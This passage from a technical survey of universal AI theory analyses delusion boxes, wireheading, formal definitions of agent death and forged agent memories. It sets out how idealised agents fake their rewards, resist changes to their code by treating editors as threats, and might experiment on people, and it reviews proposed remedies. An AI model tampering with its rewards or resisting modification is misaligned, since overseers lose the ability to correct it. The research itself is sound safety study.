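The argument implies that an agent that has faked its reward is still dangerous if others can change its code. It can't increase its reward any further, but it can lose it, so it has a reason to put all its intelligence into preventing those changes.

The definitions don't quite match. The survival agent's utility depends on the current code, cₜ, while the argument uses the previous code, cₜ₋₁, because the program that set the box ran one step earlier. As a result, what happens to the code at the very end of the planning window affects the survival agent's utility but not the reward-maximiser's. Shifting one definition by a step would fix this.

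Extending the result to agents that have to learn needs a separate argument. Ring and Orseau consider it reasonable to assume that a learning agent will behave similarly to its informed version and become identical to it in the limit. But in their two-action example, a survival agent can stop exploring before it understands its environment, so it may never come to behave like the informed agent.

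### What depends on the special case

This argument depends mostly on the restriction to two programs. Suppose the code could be any program, including a very short one that only sets the box to 1 at every step. In a safe environment, this program earns as much reward as the original, so the reward-maximiser would be indifferent between them, but the survival agent would insist on the original. If people were likely to delete the original but not the short program, the reward-maximiser would prefer to switch.

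The companion paper supports the same conclusion. Its simpleton receives a reward of 1 forever, so the reinforcement-learning agent accepts the Simpleton Gambit, while the survival agent declines it. The two agents make the same choice in the later paper only because the simpleton there receives a reward of 0.

In general, the reward-maximiser protects its supply of reward, and it protects its code only when that supply depends on the code. In a dangerous world, where a trivial program couldn't defend itself, this still leads to something close to survival. Nothing can damage the box in Ring and Orseau's model, but real reward hardware can break or lose power, so a reward-maximiser may also have to guard the hardware, which the survival agent has no reason to do.

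The condition about the true reward matters less, because the box can usually change the reward and leave everything else alone. It does matter when a fall in the true reward is the only sign of an approaching danger, since an agent that overwrites the reward with 1 will miss it. To catch the sign, that agent would have to switch off the box from time to time and accept a lower reward while it checks, whereas the survival agent can check without this loss.

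The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents always face this problem because the box blinds them. Ring and Orseau expect the goal-seeker either to pursue its goal honestly or to find a safe state first and then use the box for as long as it needs. They suggest it might reach a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. In this model, anyone who can edit the agent's code is a threat. The prediction-seeker faces what they call a "cruel dilemma", because it must look at the world to stay safe but makes prediction errors whenever it looks.

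The knowledge-seeking agent also needs its code, but keeping it is not enough. Ring and Orseau explain why with a simpler agent that scores 1 whenever an observation surprises it. This agent must keep its code, because without it the agent sees only predictable 0s. But it also isn't surprised if it stays somewhere safe where nothing happens, so it has to keep interacting with the world, although the risk of death makes it more timid.

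### Knowledge-seeking as a design for general AI

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since it alone behaves as its designers intended. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau developed the agent further and proved that it converges to optimal behaviour for a class of horizon functions. He presented it as more autonomous than AIXI because it needs no teacher to supply rewards.

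This supports only part of their conclusion. The agent resists one form of self-deception, but in the companion paper it accepts the Simpleton Gambit as an experiment, so it can still be corrupted in at least one other way. Because the agent needs no teacher, people also have no obvious way to set it a task. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) objected that the agent's utility and horizon functions are very specialised, whereas designers need a way to prevent delusion in agents with many different aims.

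The 2011 agent also mistakes noise for information, which Orseau accepted one could call a form of self-delusion too. It does this because it looks for observations to which it gave a low probability. In a deterministic world, an observation can be improbable only because the agent doesn't yet know which environment it is in, but noise can make an observation improbable even to an agent that knows everything there is to know.

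Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses. It can watch a detuned television that shows one of 256 equally likely patterns, or pull a lever that gives a reward under only one of the hypotheses.

| Option | Probability of what the agent sees | Surprise | Reduction in uncertainty about the hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the television | 1/256 | 8 bits | 0 bits |
| Pull the lever | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

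The 2011 agent watches the television, even though both hypotheses predict the same noise and watching can't tell it which is true. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) fixed this by changing the agent's utility to the quantity in the last column, which is the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of its beliefs before an observation minus the entropy afterwards. With this utility, the agent pulls the lever. They showed that the new agent doesn't count noise as information, avoids inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

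Leike (2016) notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that when every possible environment is deterministic, seeking information is the same as seeking surprise, measured in bits as in the table. Even without noise, however, a surprise-seeking agent can fail to seek knowledge because its environments may stop producing observations, as Leike and Hutter (2015) showed with an example in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*.

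*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) tested simplified versions of these agents, planning only six steps ahead, in a 10 × 10 grid maze. One tile dispensed a reward at random, 75% of the time. When the agents knew everything about the maze except where the dispenser was, the older agents found it and stayed there, because it was the only remaining source of randomness. The repaired agent had nothing left to learn and wandered. When the agents also had to learn the maze's layout, the repaired agent explored considerably more than the others. In one run, it found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440.

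Ring and Orseau don't discuss what a knowledge-seeking agent would do to people. Its utility function gives people no special importance, so they matter to it only as a source of information. They are complicated and hard to predict, which is a reason to keep them alive and study them, but also a reason to find out how they react to harm. The repaired agent avoids traps, which Orseau described as situations in which the agent's observations are the same whatever it does. This would not protect people, because an experiment could kill many of them and leave the agent free to go on learning.

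A result about reward-maximising agents makes this worry more concrete. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a proof that any agent that explores enough to become optimal in general environments must eventually try every possible sequence of actions, even those that destroy it. The proof doesn't directly cover knowledge-seeking agents, but it is relevant to them because exploration is their whole purpose.

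### Utility defined over a model of the world

Hibbard kept the idea of an agent with a goal, but made the goal refer to the world rather than to the agent's observations. He gives his dogs as an example. When they are out of sight, he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are rather than what he can see. A film on television gives him false observations, but they don't change his beliefs about the real world because he knows it is a film.

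His agent first learns a model of its environment, *q*, which is the program that best explains its history of actions and observations. It then calculates utility from the internal states of that model:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here *z* is a possible history of the model's hidden states, and the agent averages over all these histories. The model includes the agent's actions, so the agent can tell when it has faked an observation and doesn't treat it as evidence about the world.

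In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent can directly observe a variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value. By watching the variable, it is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. With a delusion box it would lose track of the variable and average 0.5, so it doesn't use the box. In his other example, the agent can never see the variable it has to match and must infer it from two others. This agent doesn't use the box either, because a 1% chance of disruption at each step makes old observations unreliable.

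Hibbard's examples count against Orseau's suggestion that only knowledge is impossible to fake. Hibbard points out that they don't contradict the 2011 arguments, because those arguments concern utility functions that depend only on observations.

He acknowledges several limits. He gives two examples but no general proof. The designer must describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, and the model may turn out to contain nothing that matches the description. In a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so it loses its reason to avoid the box, though it gains no reason to use it.

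*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gave a simple formal version of the argument. Wireheading is the common name for this kind of tampering, after rats that neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains. The paper divides the state of the world into the condition of the agent's sensors and everything else. If utility depends only on everything else, the agent has no incentive to tamper with its sensors. But a utility function over the world can also depend on the sensors. In the paper's counterexample, the function values each state by the reward that the sensors register in it, and the agent tampers. Defining utility over a world model is therefore not enough unless the function also ignores the agent's own sensors.

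The problem returns if the agent has to learn its goal from rewards. In Everitt and Hutter's chess example, an agent believes there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth 1. The agent can fake the evidence about what it should want by losing on purpose and fixing its reward sensor at 1. A reward of 1 after a loss would convince it that losing is good, so it expects a utility of 1 from this plan, compared with 0 from a neutral position.

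As a remedy, Everitt and Hutter allow the agent to take only actions for which the rewards it expects to see match what its current beliefs about the goal imply. Under this rule, the agent values losing at 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, and avoids it. In a simulation with 20 possible states, an ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state with faked rewards, while under most settings the new agent could choose only states without them. The theory covers a single action followed by a single reward, and they left longer sequences as an open question.

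### Making a universal agent afraid of novelty

Ebtekar and Cohen give the most recent formal result on this problem for agents like AIXI. Their agent still maximises reward, but it is pessimistic. The rewards it actually receives lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a very low reward, −L. Once it is used to high rewards, it can gain little from an untried scheme but could lose a great deal.

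For example, suppose an agent usually receives a reward of 0.9 per step and expects tampering to bring either 1 per step forever or the worst possible reward forever. If the worst reward is 0, the agent tampers whenever it puts the chance of the bad outcome below 10%. If the worst reward is −99, it tampers only when that chance is below 0.1%. The agent can't easily use experience to lower its estimate of that chance, because it has never seen what follows such an action.

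Pessimism alone could leave the agent paralysed, so Ebtekar and Cohen add one or more trusted mentors, which may be people or other AI systems. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or lower, and also at random times, so that the agent can learn from the mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, on almost all steps. They also proved a safety property: if a short program can recognise a type of event, the agent's own reward-maximising choices will not cause an event of that type before a mentor has.

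In Ring and Orseau's model, the box program is part of the action, so a short program could recognise the first attempt to fake a reward. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent would therefore not use the box unless a mentor had done so first. This guarantee is weaker for tampering that can't be described briefly, and it depends on the mentors being safe. It also doesn't extend to Ring and Orseau's mortal agents, because the environment in Ebtekar and Cohen's model can't rewrite the agent's code.

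The share of actions that mentors choose eventually shrinks to zero, but slowly. Under the schedule in the performance theorem, if each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%, mentors would still choose about 70% of the actions around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth.

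## What it means for an agent to die

Orseau and Ring tied an agent's death to its code. Later work in universal AI tied it to the agent's experience instead, and the choice affects what an agent will do to stay alive. The literature contains three definitions:

- Death is a change of code. An agent dies when something replaces its program with one that no longer pursues its goal.
- Death is a state with no way out. An agent dies when it begins to receive the same observation and reward forever, whatever it does.
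- Death is the end of the sequence. An agent dies when no further observation arrives, so that it never acts again. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AIXI's prior already contains a number that can serve as the probability of this.

The word "mortal" has other uses in computing. Geoffrey Hinton's term "mortal computation" describes systems in which what has been learned depends on the particular hardware and disappears with it. In artificial-life research, *Mortal Machines* (2025) considers what death could mean for programs that people can copy, pause, reset or erase.

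### Four test cases

| Case | Change of code | State with no way out | End of the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it | Dead for one step | Alive | Alive |
| The agent installs a better program for the same goal | Alive | Alive | Alive |
| The original stops for good, but a copy continues on another machine | Depends on whether the copy counts | Depends on whether the copy counts | Depends on whether the copy counts |
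| The code is intact, but the observation and reward never change again | Alive | Dead | Alive |

Death by code change can be temporary, like the deletion in Ring and Orseau's two-action environment from the previous section, but the other two definitions make death permanent.

The survival agent would also count the upgrade as death, since it accepts no change to its code, not even a bug fix. Whether a program still pursues the same goal is closer to what people normally mean by survival, but is much harder to check than whether two texts match.

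None of the definitions settles whether an agent has died if a copy of it survives. In Ring and Orseau's model, the oracle runs only one program, so a copy elsewhere would be part of the environment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, observe that under some theories of personal identity, an agent with a working copy has not really been destroyed. Orseau raised a similar difficulty in conversation with Muehlhauser. If an AI system can duplicate itself and spread its parts over many computers and robots, it is unclear how to identify it as a single entity.

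The trapped agent still has its goal and its intelligence but can't use them. How bad the trap is for the agent depends on the reward it gets there. A trap that gives the maximum reward of 1 forever is the best possible outcome for a reward-maximiser, as is accepting the Simpleton Gambit when the offer is genuine. Under any of the definitions, an agent avoids death only if its utility function makes death worse than the alternatives.

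### Why AIXI's probabilities fall short of 1

The weight ρ(h) counts every program that has correctly output the history so far. Some of these programs will never output anything else, because they halt or compute forever. Their weight is part of ρ(h), but it doesn't add to the probability of any next observation.

Suppose that programs with 60% of the remaining weight output a 0 next, programs with 30% output a 1, and programs with the last 10% output nothing. The probabilities of the possible observations then add up to only 0.9. A probability assignment whose total may fall short of 1 is a semimeasure. Martin and colleagues define the shortfall after a history *h* and an action *a* as

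L(ha) = 1 − Σₒ ρ(o | ha)

which is 0.1 in this example.

AIXI can't leave out the silent programs, because identifying all of them is a form of the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. A computer can run all the programs in parallel and add a program's weight to the total for 0 or 1 once it outputs that symbol. These totals only rise, and they approach the correct values, so they are called lower semicomputable, meaning that a computer can approximate them from below. This method can't total the weight of the silent programs, because a program that has been silent for a billion steps may still output something on the next.

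There are two obvious repairs, and both have drawbacks. One is to add a symbol, "HALTED", and give it the missing probability. *Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations*, a list of research questions on LessWrong, notes that the resulting probabilities are no longer lower semicomputable. The other is Solomonoff normalisation, which divides each probability by the total, so that 0.6 and 0.3 become 2/3 and 1/3. This amounts to ignoring the programs that output no next symbol.

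Martin and colleagues proposed keeping the gap and interpreting it as the probability of death. Formally, an agent is a function that takes a history ending in an observation and returns an action. If no observation arrives, the function has no input and the interaction stops. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also interprets the gap as the probability that the sequence ends at that point, but doesn't use the word "death". This definition of death can represent any sequence of death probabilities, because there is always a semimeasure with exactly those gaps.

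### Why death is worth 0

The value formula averages over the observations that might come next. If none comes, there is no term to add, so that outcome contributes 0. Martin and colleagues made this precise by building a second environment for each environment whose observation probabilities sum to less than 1. The second environment assigns the missing probability to a "death" observation, which carries a reward of 0 and repeats forever. They proved that every policy has the same value in both environments, since all the added terms are multiplied by 0.

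A reward-maximiser therefore behaves as if death were a state with no way out and a reward of 0, even though nobody chose that number. This makes death the worst outcome if possible rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best if they run from −1 to 0. Martin and colleagues proved that, with non-negative rewards, an agent that knows its true environment never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided that some other action has positive value. With negative rewards, the same agent takes such an action whenever it can.

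This is odd because the choice of zero point normally makes no difference. If a designer subtracts 1 from every reward, each option loses the same amount and the ranking stays the same. But when death is a gap in the probabilities, only the living lose anything. Suppose an agent receives 0.6 per step and counts the next ten steps:

| | Live for ten steps | Die now, with death as a gap | Die now, with death as a state whose reward shifts too |
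|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| After subtracting 1 from every reward | −4 | 0 | −10 |

The original agent preserves itself. After the subtraction, living gives a reward of −0.4 per step, so the agent prefers to die. If its designer had modelled death as an ordinary state and shifted the reward for death as well, the agent would still prefer to live.

A smaller shift in rewards can make an agent reckless without making it suicidal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the sequence ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step *t* has a weight of 1/2^t. Always choosing action 1 has a value of 1. Always choosing action 2 has a value of 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, because the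 chance of surviving to each reward halves at every step, as the weight does. The agent therefore chooses action 1. If its designer subtracts 1 from both rewards, neither becomes negative, but the value of action 1 falls to 0 and that of action 2 to 1/3, so the agent chooses action 2 at every step until it dies.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the zero point as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would want to destroy itself, so it would do that once it was capable enough, instead of improving itself into a superintelligence. Other proposals of this kind need an explicit condition that the agent must not violate, and a clever agent might find a way around it. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that giving it a relatively safe way to self-destruct is a significant design problem. The device also depends on how the agent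 models its own end, because an agent that expects its negative rewards to continue after its computer is gone has no reason to destroy the computer.

### Why survival makes the agent more confident

AIXI has to estimate its risk of death. In a safe environment, the estimate correctly falls to zero. Martin and colleagues proved that it also falls to zero in a risky environment.

The proof compares the true, risky environment with a safe twin, which is the same environment after Solomonoff normalisation. The twin assigns observations the same relative probabilities, but in it the agent always survives. Each time the agent survives a risk, the twin gains weight relative to the true environment. The table shows what happens if the agent starts with equal weight on both and the true risk of death is 10% per step.

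| Steps survived | Belief in the safe twin | Estimated chance of death at the next step | Survivors out of 1,000 agents in the risky world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 74% | 2.6% | 349 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.05% | 5 |

An agent that faces a constant risk of death will almost certainly die eventually. The result describes what the agent would come to believe if it kept surviving.

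This confidence is reasonable in the sense that it is correct on average. If 1,000 agents start in the safe world and 1,000 in the risky one, about 1,005 are alive after 50 steps, and 99.5% of them are in the safe world. The five survivors in the risky world are just as confident, but about half of them will die within the next seven steps. They can't find out that they are wrong, because only their own death would be evidence for the risky world. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect.

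People learn about deadly risks partly by watching others die. That wouldn't help AIXI choose between these two hypotheses, because the safe twin predicts the same deaths among others and exempts only the agent. The twin's only disadvantage is its additional rule, which lowers its initial weight. If the rule takes 20 bits, the twin starts at about a millionth of the weight of the true environment. At a 10% risk of death per step, 132 steps of survival make up the difference. Whether AIXI's confidence is reasonable therefore depends on whether "I am the exception" should carry a fixed penalty that survival can outweigh, and most people would probably want the penalty to be larger.

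The agent gains this confidence only about risks it has taken. In another example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. An agent with positive rewards never jumps, so it never sees evidence that jumping is safe and can go on believing that a jump would kill it. AIXI can thus become sure that it will live forever without believing that it would survive every action.

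Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, had already doubted that AIXI would predict its own death. Every run of empty observations and every punishment it remembers has ended, so a permanent end would not look like the simplest continuation. The silent programs partly answer this objection because they give death some probability even without evidence for it. But the agent's estimate of that probability falls as it survives, so the objection is stronger for an agent with a long history of narrow escapes.

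### The gap as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the gap has anything to do with death. A program that stops producing output may represent a world that ends, or just a hypothesis that makes no further predictions. They know of no strong argument that the gap tends to match an agent's real chance of dying.

They instead treat the missing probability as ignorance. The agent considers every ordinary probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. In the earlier example, the chance of a 0 could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.7, and the chance of a 1 from 0.3 to 0.4. The agent then judges each policy by the least favourable of these distributions. The resulting value is a Choquet integral, a kind of average that still works when probabilities don't add up to 1.

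Wyeth and Hutter proved that assuming the worst about the missing probability gives AIXI's usual value function whenever there are finitely many possible rewards, none is negative, and one is 0. The worst possible continuation is then a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. With such rewards, AIXI as Hutter originally defined it behaves the same whether the missing probability is interpreted as death or as ignorance.

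They lead to different choices when 0 isn't the lowest possible reward. The suicidal agent above can receive anything from −1 to 0. If it treats the gap as ignorance, it has to allow for −1 per step after its "death", which is worse than the −0.4 it gets by living, so it preserves itself. In general, an agent that treats the gap this way doesn't change its choices when a constant is subtracted from every reward.

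The perilous environment shows the problem with this interpretation. Its lowest possible reward is 1, so even the most pessimistic agent assumes that it will keep receiving 1 per step after the sequence ends. This raises the value of always choosing action 2 from 2/3 to 4/3, above the safe policy's value of 1. If the gap really is death, the agent's preference for action 2 gets it killed, because it treats a reward of 1 per step as the worst that can follow.

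A designer could avoid both problems by assigning a value to death. Wyeth and Hutter's general version of AIXI allows this because its utility function covers histories that end as well as those that continue forever. The function must be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future can't change the utility much. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. They also found that the ignorance interpretation has a technical advantage. Under suitable conditions, a computer can approximate its values from below, whereas the standard value function generally loses this property when some rewards are negative.

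Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory. They point out that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and that a well-founded normalisation method might be better than either interpretation.

### Exploration and destruction

An agent that knew which actions were deadly could avoid them, but a learning agent may have to find out by trying them. The proof about exploration discussed in the previous section, which Ebtekar and Cohen relied on, comes from Cohen and colleagues. It applies to agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning that they eventually do as well as any agent could from the position they have reached. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents one such agent, Inq, which has a bounded horizon and explores more when it expects to learn more.

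Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment offers no "heaven", a course of action that brings almost the maximum reward forever. Suppose the agent has tried a certain sequence of actions 99 times and never tries it again. Another computable world matches everything the agent has seen, but in that world the hundredth attempt leads to heaven, so the agent would fall short of the best policy forever. An asymptotically optimal agent has to succeed in that world too, so it must make the hundredth attempt. The same argument applies to every later attempt, so the agent never stops trying the sequence.

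If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue. The agent can escape only if destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that it no longer gets recognisable opportunities to bring it about. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose every means of destroying itself without losing most of its other abilities. They conclude that the agent will be either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. For the three main agents known to be asymptotically optimal, including Inq, this holds even if there is a heaven.

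Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destruction" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes, but they found objections to every simple definition. The theorem doesn't need a definition because it applies to any event that the agent could repeatedly risk causing, including a change of code that would show in the agent's history. It doesn't use gaps in the probabilities, since all its environments produce observations forever.

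The standard of optimality is also part of the problem, because it compares a trapped agent only with other agents in the same trap. This is also why Orseau and Ring's simpletons counted as optimal.

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Cohen and colleagues use an example to show how it can stop exploring. An agent can always take a reward of 0.5. Its other action gives 0 at first, but might begin to give 1 at some unknown step and continue forever. The agent initially thinks there is a 1/2 chance that this will never happen and a 1/4 chance that the action gives 1 from the start. With a discount of 10% per step, trying the action immediately is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give 1 falls to 1/103. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so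 the agent stops trying. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable given their theorem, although the agent may miss a lot of reward.

Their own agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor and has a performance guarantee similar to that of Ebtekar and Cohen's later agent. Mentee asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. The mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger, because some deadly sequences of actions are so complicated and unfamiliar that a human mentor would never try them, even without knowing they were deadly.

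## Agents whose memory the environment can rewrite

The agents discussed so far could lose their code or fake their observations, but they always had a correct record of their past actions and observations. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring instead assumed that the agent's code is safe but the environment writes its memory. They had in mind both accidents, such as amnesia after a car crash, and attacks, such as false memories planted by hypnosis. They wanted to know whether an agent with unlimited computing power could tell a false memory from a true one, and how it should act if it couldn't.

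### True and counterfeit histories

In the standard model, the environment outputs one observation at a time and the agent adds it to its record. In this model, the environment outputs the whole record at every step:

mₜ₊₁ = oₜ

Here mₜ is the agent's memory at step *t*, and oₜ is a complete list of actions and observations, which may be false. The agent starts with an empty memory. It assumes that whatever list it finds is true and applies the usual choice rule to it.

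| Term | Meaning | Can the agent check it? |
|---|---|---|
| True history | The memory grows by one action and one observation per step, and earlier entries never change | No, because it never sees its earlier memories |
| Counterfeit history | Any history that is not true | Sometimes |
| Policy-consistent history | Every recorded action is the one the agent's policy would have chosen after the observations recorded before it | Yes, by rerunning its policy |
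| Watch-consistent history | The memory has one entry for each step that has passed | Yes, if it has a trustworthy clock |

The definition of a true history is too weak in one respect. An environment that recorded action 0 at every step, whatever the agent did, would satisfy it, because no entry would ever change. The definition should also require each new entry to contain the action the agent took. Orseau and Ring seem to assume this in their first theorem.

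By that theorem, some memories are provably counterfeit. The agent can work out what it would have done after each recorded observation and compare that with the recorded actions. Its policy is deterministic and its code hasn't changed, so any mismatch means the memory was altered. In the lever example from the first section, the agent always tries the uncertain second lever first. If it remembers starting with the first lever, its memory is false. The test can also expose false observations. Suppose the second lever gave 0, the agent went back to the first lever, and someone then changed the 0 in its memory to a 1. The agent would never have abandoned a lever that gave 1, so the altered record contradicts its policy.

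The second theorem describes a forgery that this test can't detect. The environment lets the agent interact normally for *N* steps. It then deletes the second half of those steps from the agent's memory, changes the last remaining observation, and continues from there. Nothing in the record conflicts with the agent's policy, because the agent chose every action still in its memory and has not yet responded to the changed observation.

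If *N* is 10, the environment rewrites the memory about 100 times in the first 1,000 steps, and the agent remembers only about 500 of those steps. Anyone who controlled the memory could question the agent by repeatedly returning it to the same situation, changing the last thing it saw, and watching how it reacts. AI developers do something similar when they test a system in simulation without letting it remember earlier tests. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists such testing as one application of the theory of forgetful agents.

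### Forgeries that pass both tests

An agent with a clock can detect the truncation trick, because it would know that 1,000 steps had passed when its memory held only 500 entries. Orseau and Ring therefore gave their agents a trustworthy clock and looked for forgeries that would still succeed. The environment must now generate a false history of the right length in which every action is one the agent would have chosen. This is difficult because the environment is a computer program and the ideal agent is uncomputable, so in general no program can work out what the agent would have done.

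The prediction-seeking agent loses this protection when its behaviour becomes regular. In a world where every observation is 0, or one where every observation is 1, the agent soon predicts perfectly. Orseau and Ring argue that a program can calculate the agent's actions in both worlds after some step *T*. Only finitely many actions come before *T*, so the program can store them as a list and generate the agent's complete history in either world. The environment imitates the world of 0s for *T* steps, then switches the agent's memory at every step between the history from the world of 1s and the history from the world of 0s. Each of these memories passes both tests.

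One step of this argument needs more support, because predicting the observations perfectly doesn't by itself make the agent's actions computable. In these worlds every action leads to the same observation, so the agent's choice could depend on tiny differences between the weights of other environments, which no program can calculate. The argument works if the agent settles into a regular pattern of actions, but the paper doesn't prove that it does.

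The argument that the reinforcement-learning agent is also vulnerable relies on Orseau's earlier proof that it stops exploring in some environments. Once it stops, its behaviour becomes computable, so the environment can forge its memory in the same way. A better exploration strategy may not protect the agent, because it must still spend a growing share of its time collecting reward in a computable way. If the environment can predict those times, it can change the agent's memory then.

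Encryption isn't a general solution either, because the agent can encrypt its memory only if the environment lets it write there, and not all environments do. Orseau later told Muehlhauser that obfuscation could only delay "memory hackers", even if they were attacking a natural brain.

The knowledge-seeking agent does better. Orseau and Ring argue that no environment can change its memory more than finitely many times and still pass both tests. If a program could always predict this agent's actions, there would be another possible world that differs from the true one exactly when the agent takes an action the program didn't predict. The agent would never take such an action, so it would never find out which world it was in. This contradicts Orseau's proof that the agent converges to optimal behaviour, since the agent's whole aim is to tell such worlds apart. So no program can keep predicting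 the agent's actions, and the environment has no way to determine which actions to invent.

The paper qualifies this argument by noting that the environment might not need to predict anything if it could turn the agent's real history into a consistent false one by a mechanical rule. Swapping all the 0s and 1s would fail, because the agent's first action is always the same, but subtler rules might work. For example, the environment could wait until the agent had responded to an observation and then change a detail of the observation that had not affected the response. The altered memory would pass both tests.

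Even if the claim is true, it offers limited protection. It requires a tamper-proof clock, and it doesn't limit the size of each change, so replacing the agent's entire past counts as one modification. At least one such replacement is always possible, because a program can contain a finite list of what the agent would have done in an invented world.

### Why a forgetful agent may need to act at random

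AIXI is deterministic, so it always does the same thing when it has the same memory. In Orseau and Ring's setting, the environment can write anything to an agent's memory, which need not be a list of past actions and observations. They prove in their third theorem that in some environments, every deterministic agent does worse than one that acts at random.

1. At step 1, the environment ignores the agent's action, gives a reward of 0 and sets the memory to o₀.
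2. At step 2, it stores the agent's action, a₂, gives a reward of 0 and sets the memory to o₀ again.
3. At every later step, it gives a reward of 0 and sets the memory to o₀ if the agent repeats a₂. If the agent does anything else, it gives a reward of 1 and sets the memory to o₁.

A deterministic agent takes action a₂ at step 2, when its memory is o₀. Its memory is o₀ again at step 3, so it takes a₂ again, gets nothing, and starts the next step with the same memory. This repeats forever, and its average reward is 0. (Step 1 is necessary because the agent begins with an empty memory and might act differently then.)

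An agent could instead ignore its memory and pick each of its |A| actions with equal probability. It would repeat a₂ with probability 1/|A| and earn 1 the rest of the time, so its average reward would be 1 − 1/|A|. The paper gives the average as 1/|A|, which appears to be a slip, since that is the agent's chance of earning nothing. The two figures agree when there are two actions, but with ten actions they are 0.9 and 0.1. The theorem holds either way because both are greater than 0. With the corrected figure, the random agent's advantage grows with the number of actions instead of shrinking.

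The agent needs very little randomness to do well. In an example with two actions, an agent with memory o₀ takes action 0 with 99% probability and action 1 otherwise, while with memory o₁ it always takes action 1. If a₂ is action 0, which has a 99% chance, the agent will eventually try action 1, see o₁, and repeat action 1 for a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Including the other 1% of cases, its long-run average reward is about 0.995, compared with 0.5 for tossing a coin at every step. If the agent always took action 0 with memory o₀, the average would drop to 0.

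Orseau and Ring conclude that random behaviour is fundamentally necessary in some universes, perhaps including ours, and that the traditional setting could not have shown this. The second claim needs qualifying because, as *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* notes, a 2011 proof had already established that no deterministic agent, even one with a perfect memory, can eventually perform optimally in every computable environment with chance events. An agent that explores at random can do so, for example by exploring with probability 1/t at step *t*, so that exploration becomes rarer but never stops. That agent needs randomness because it doesn't know its environment, whereas in the memory paper's example even an agent that knew exactly how the environment worked would need it.

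*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives a very similar example, which the memory paper cites. The agent has to alternate between two actions to earn a reward of *R* each time, but it has no memory and the two situations look the same. If it always takes the same action, it earns *R* at most once and −*R* at every step after that. If it tosses a coin, it earns 0 on average. An agent that could tell the situations apart would earn *R* at every step, so randomness recovers only half of what the agent loses by having no memory.

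Game theorists have worked out which kind of forgetting makes randomness useful. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe an absentminded driver who wants to leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a dangerous area worth 0, the second leads home and is worth 4, and driving past both leads to a motel worth 1. The exits look alike, and the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, he gets

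4p(1 − p) + p²

on average, which reaches its maximum of 4/3 when *p* is 2/3.

They call this condition absentmindedness, in which the decision-maker can't distinguish two points on the same path. Following a 1957 result by John Isbell, they prove that without absentmindedness some fixed plan is always at least as good as any random one. Other kinds of forgetting can lead to worse results, but choosing randomly doesn't make up for the loss.

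The agent in the third theorem is absentminded because it finds the same memory, o₀, at different steps. A trustworthy clock would solve this problem, even if the environment erased everything else. The agent could then plan to take action 0 at step 2 and action 1 from step 3 onwards, which would earn it every available reward without any randomness.

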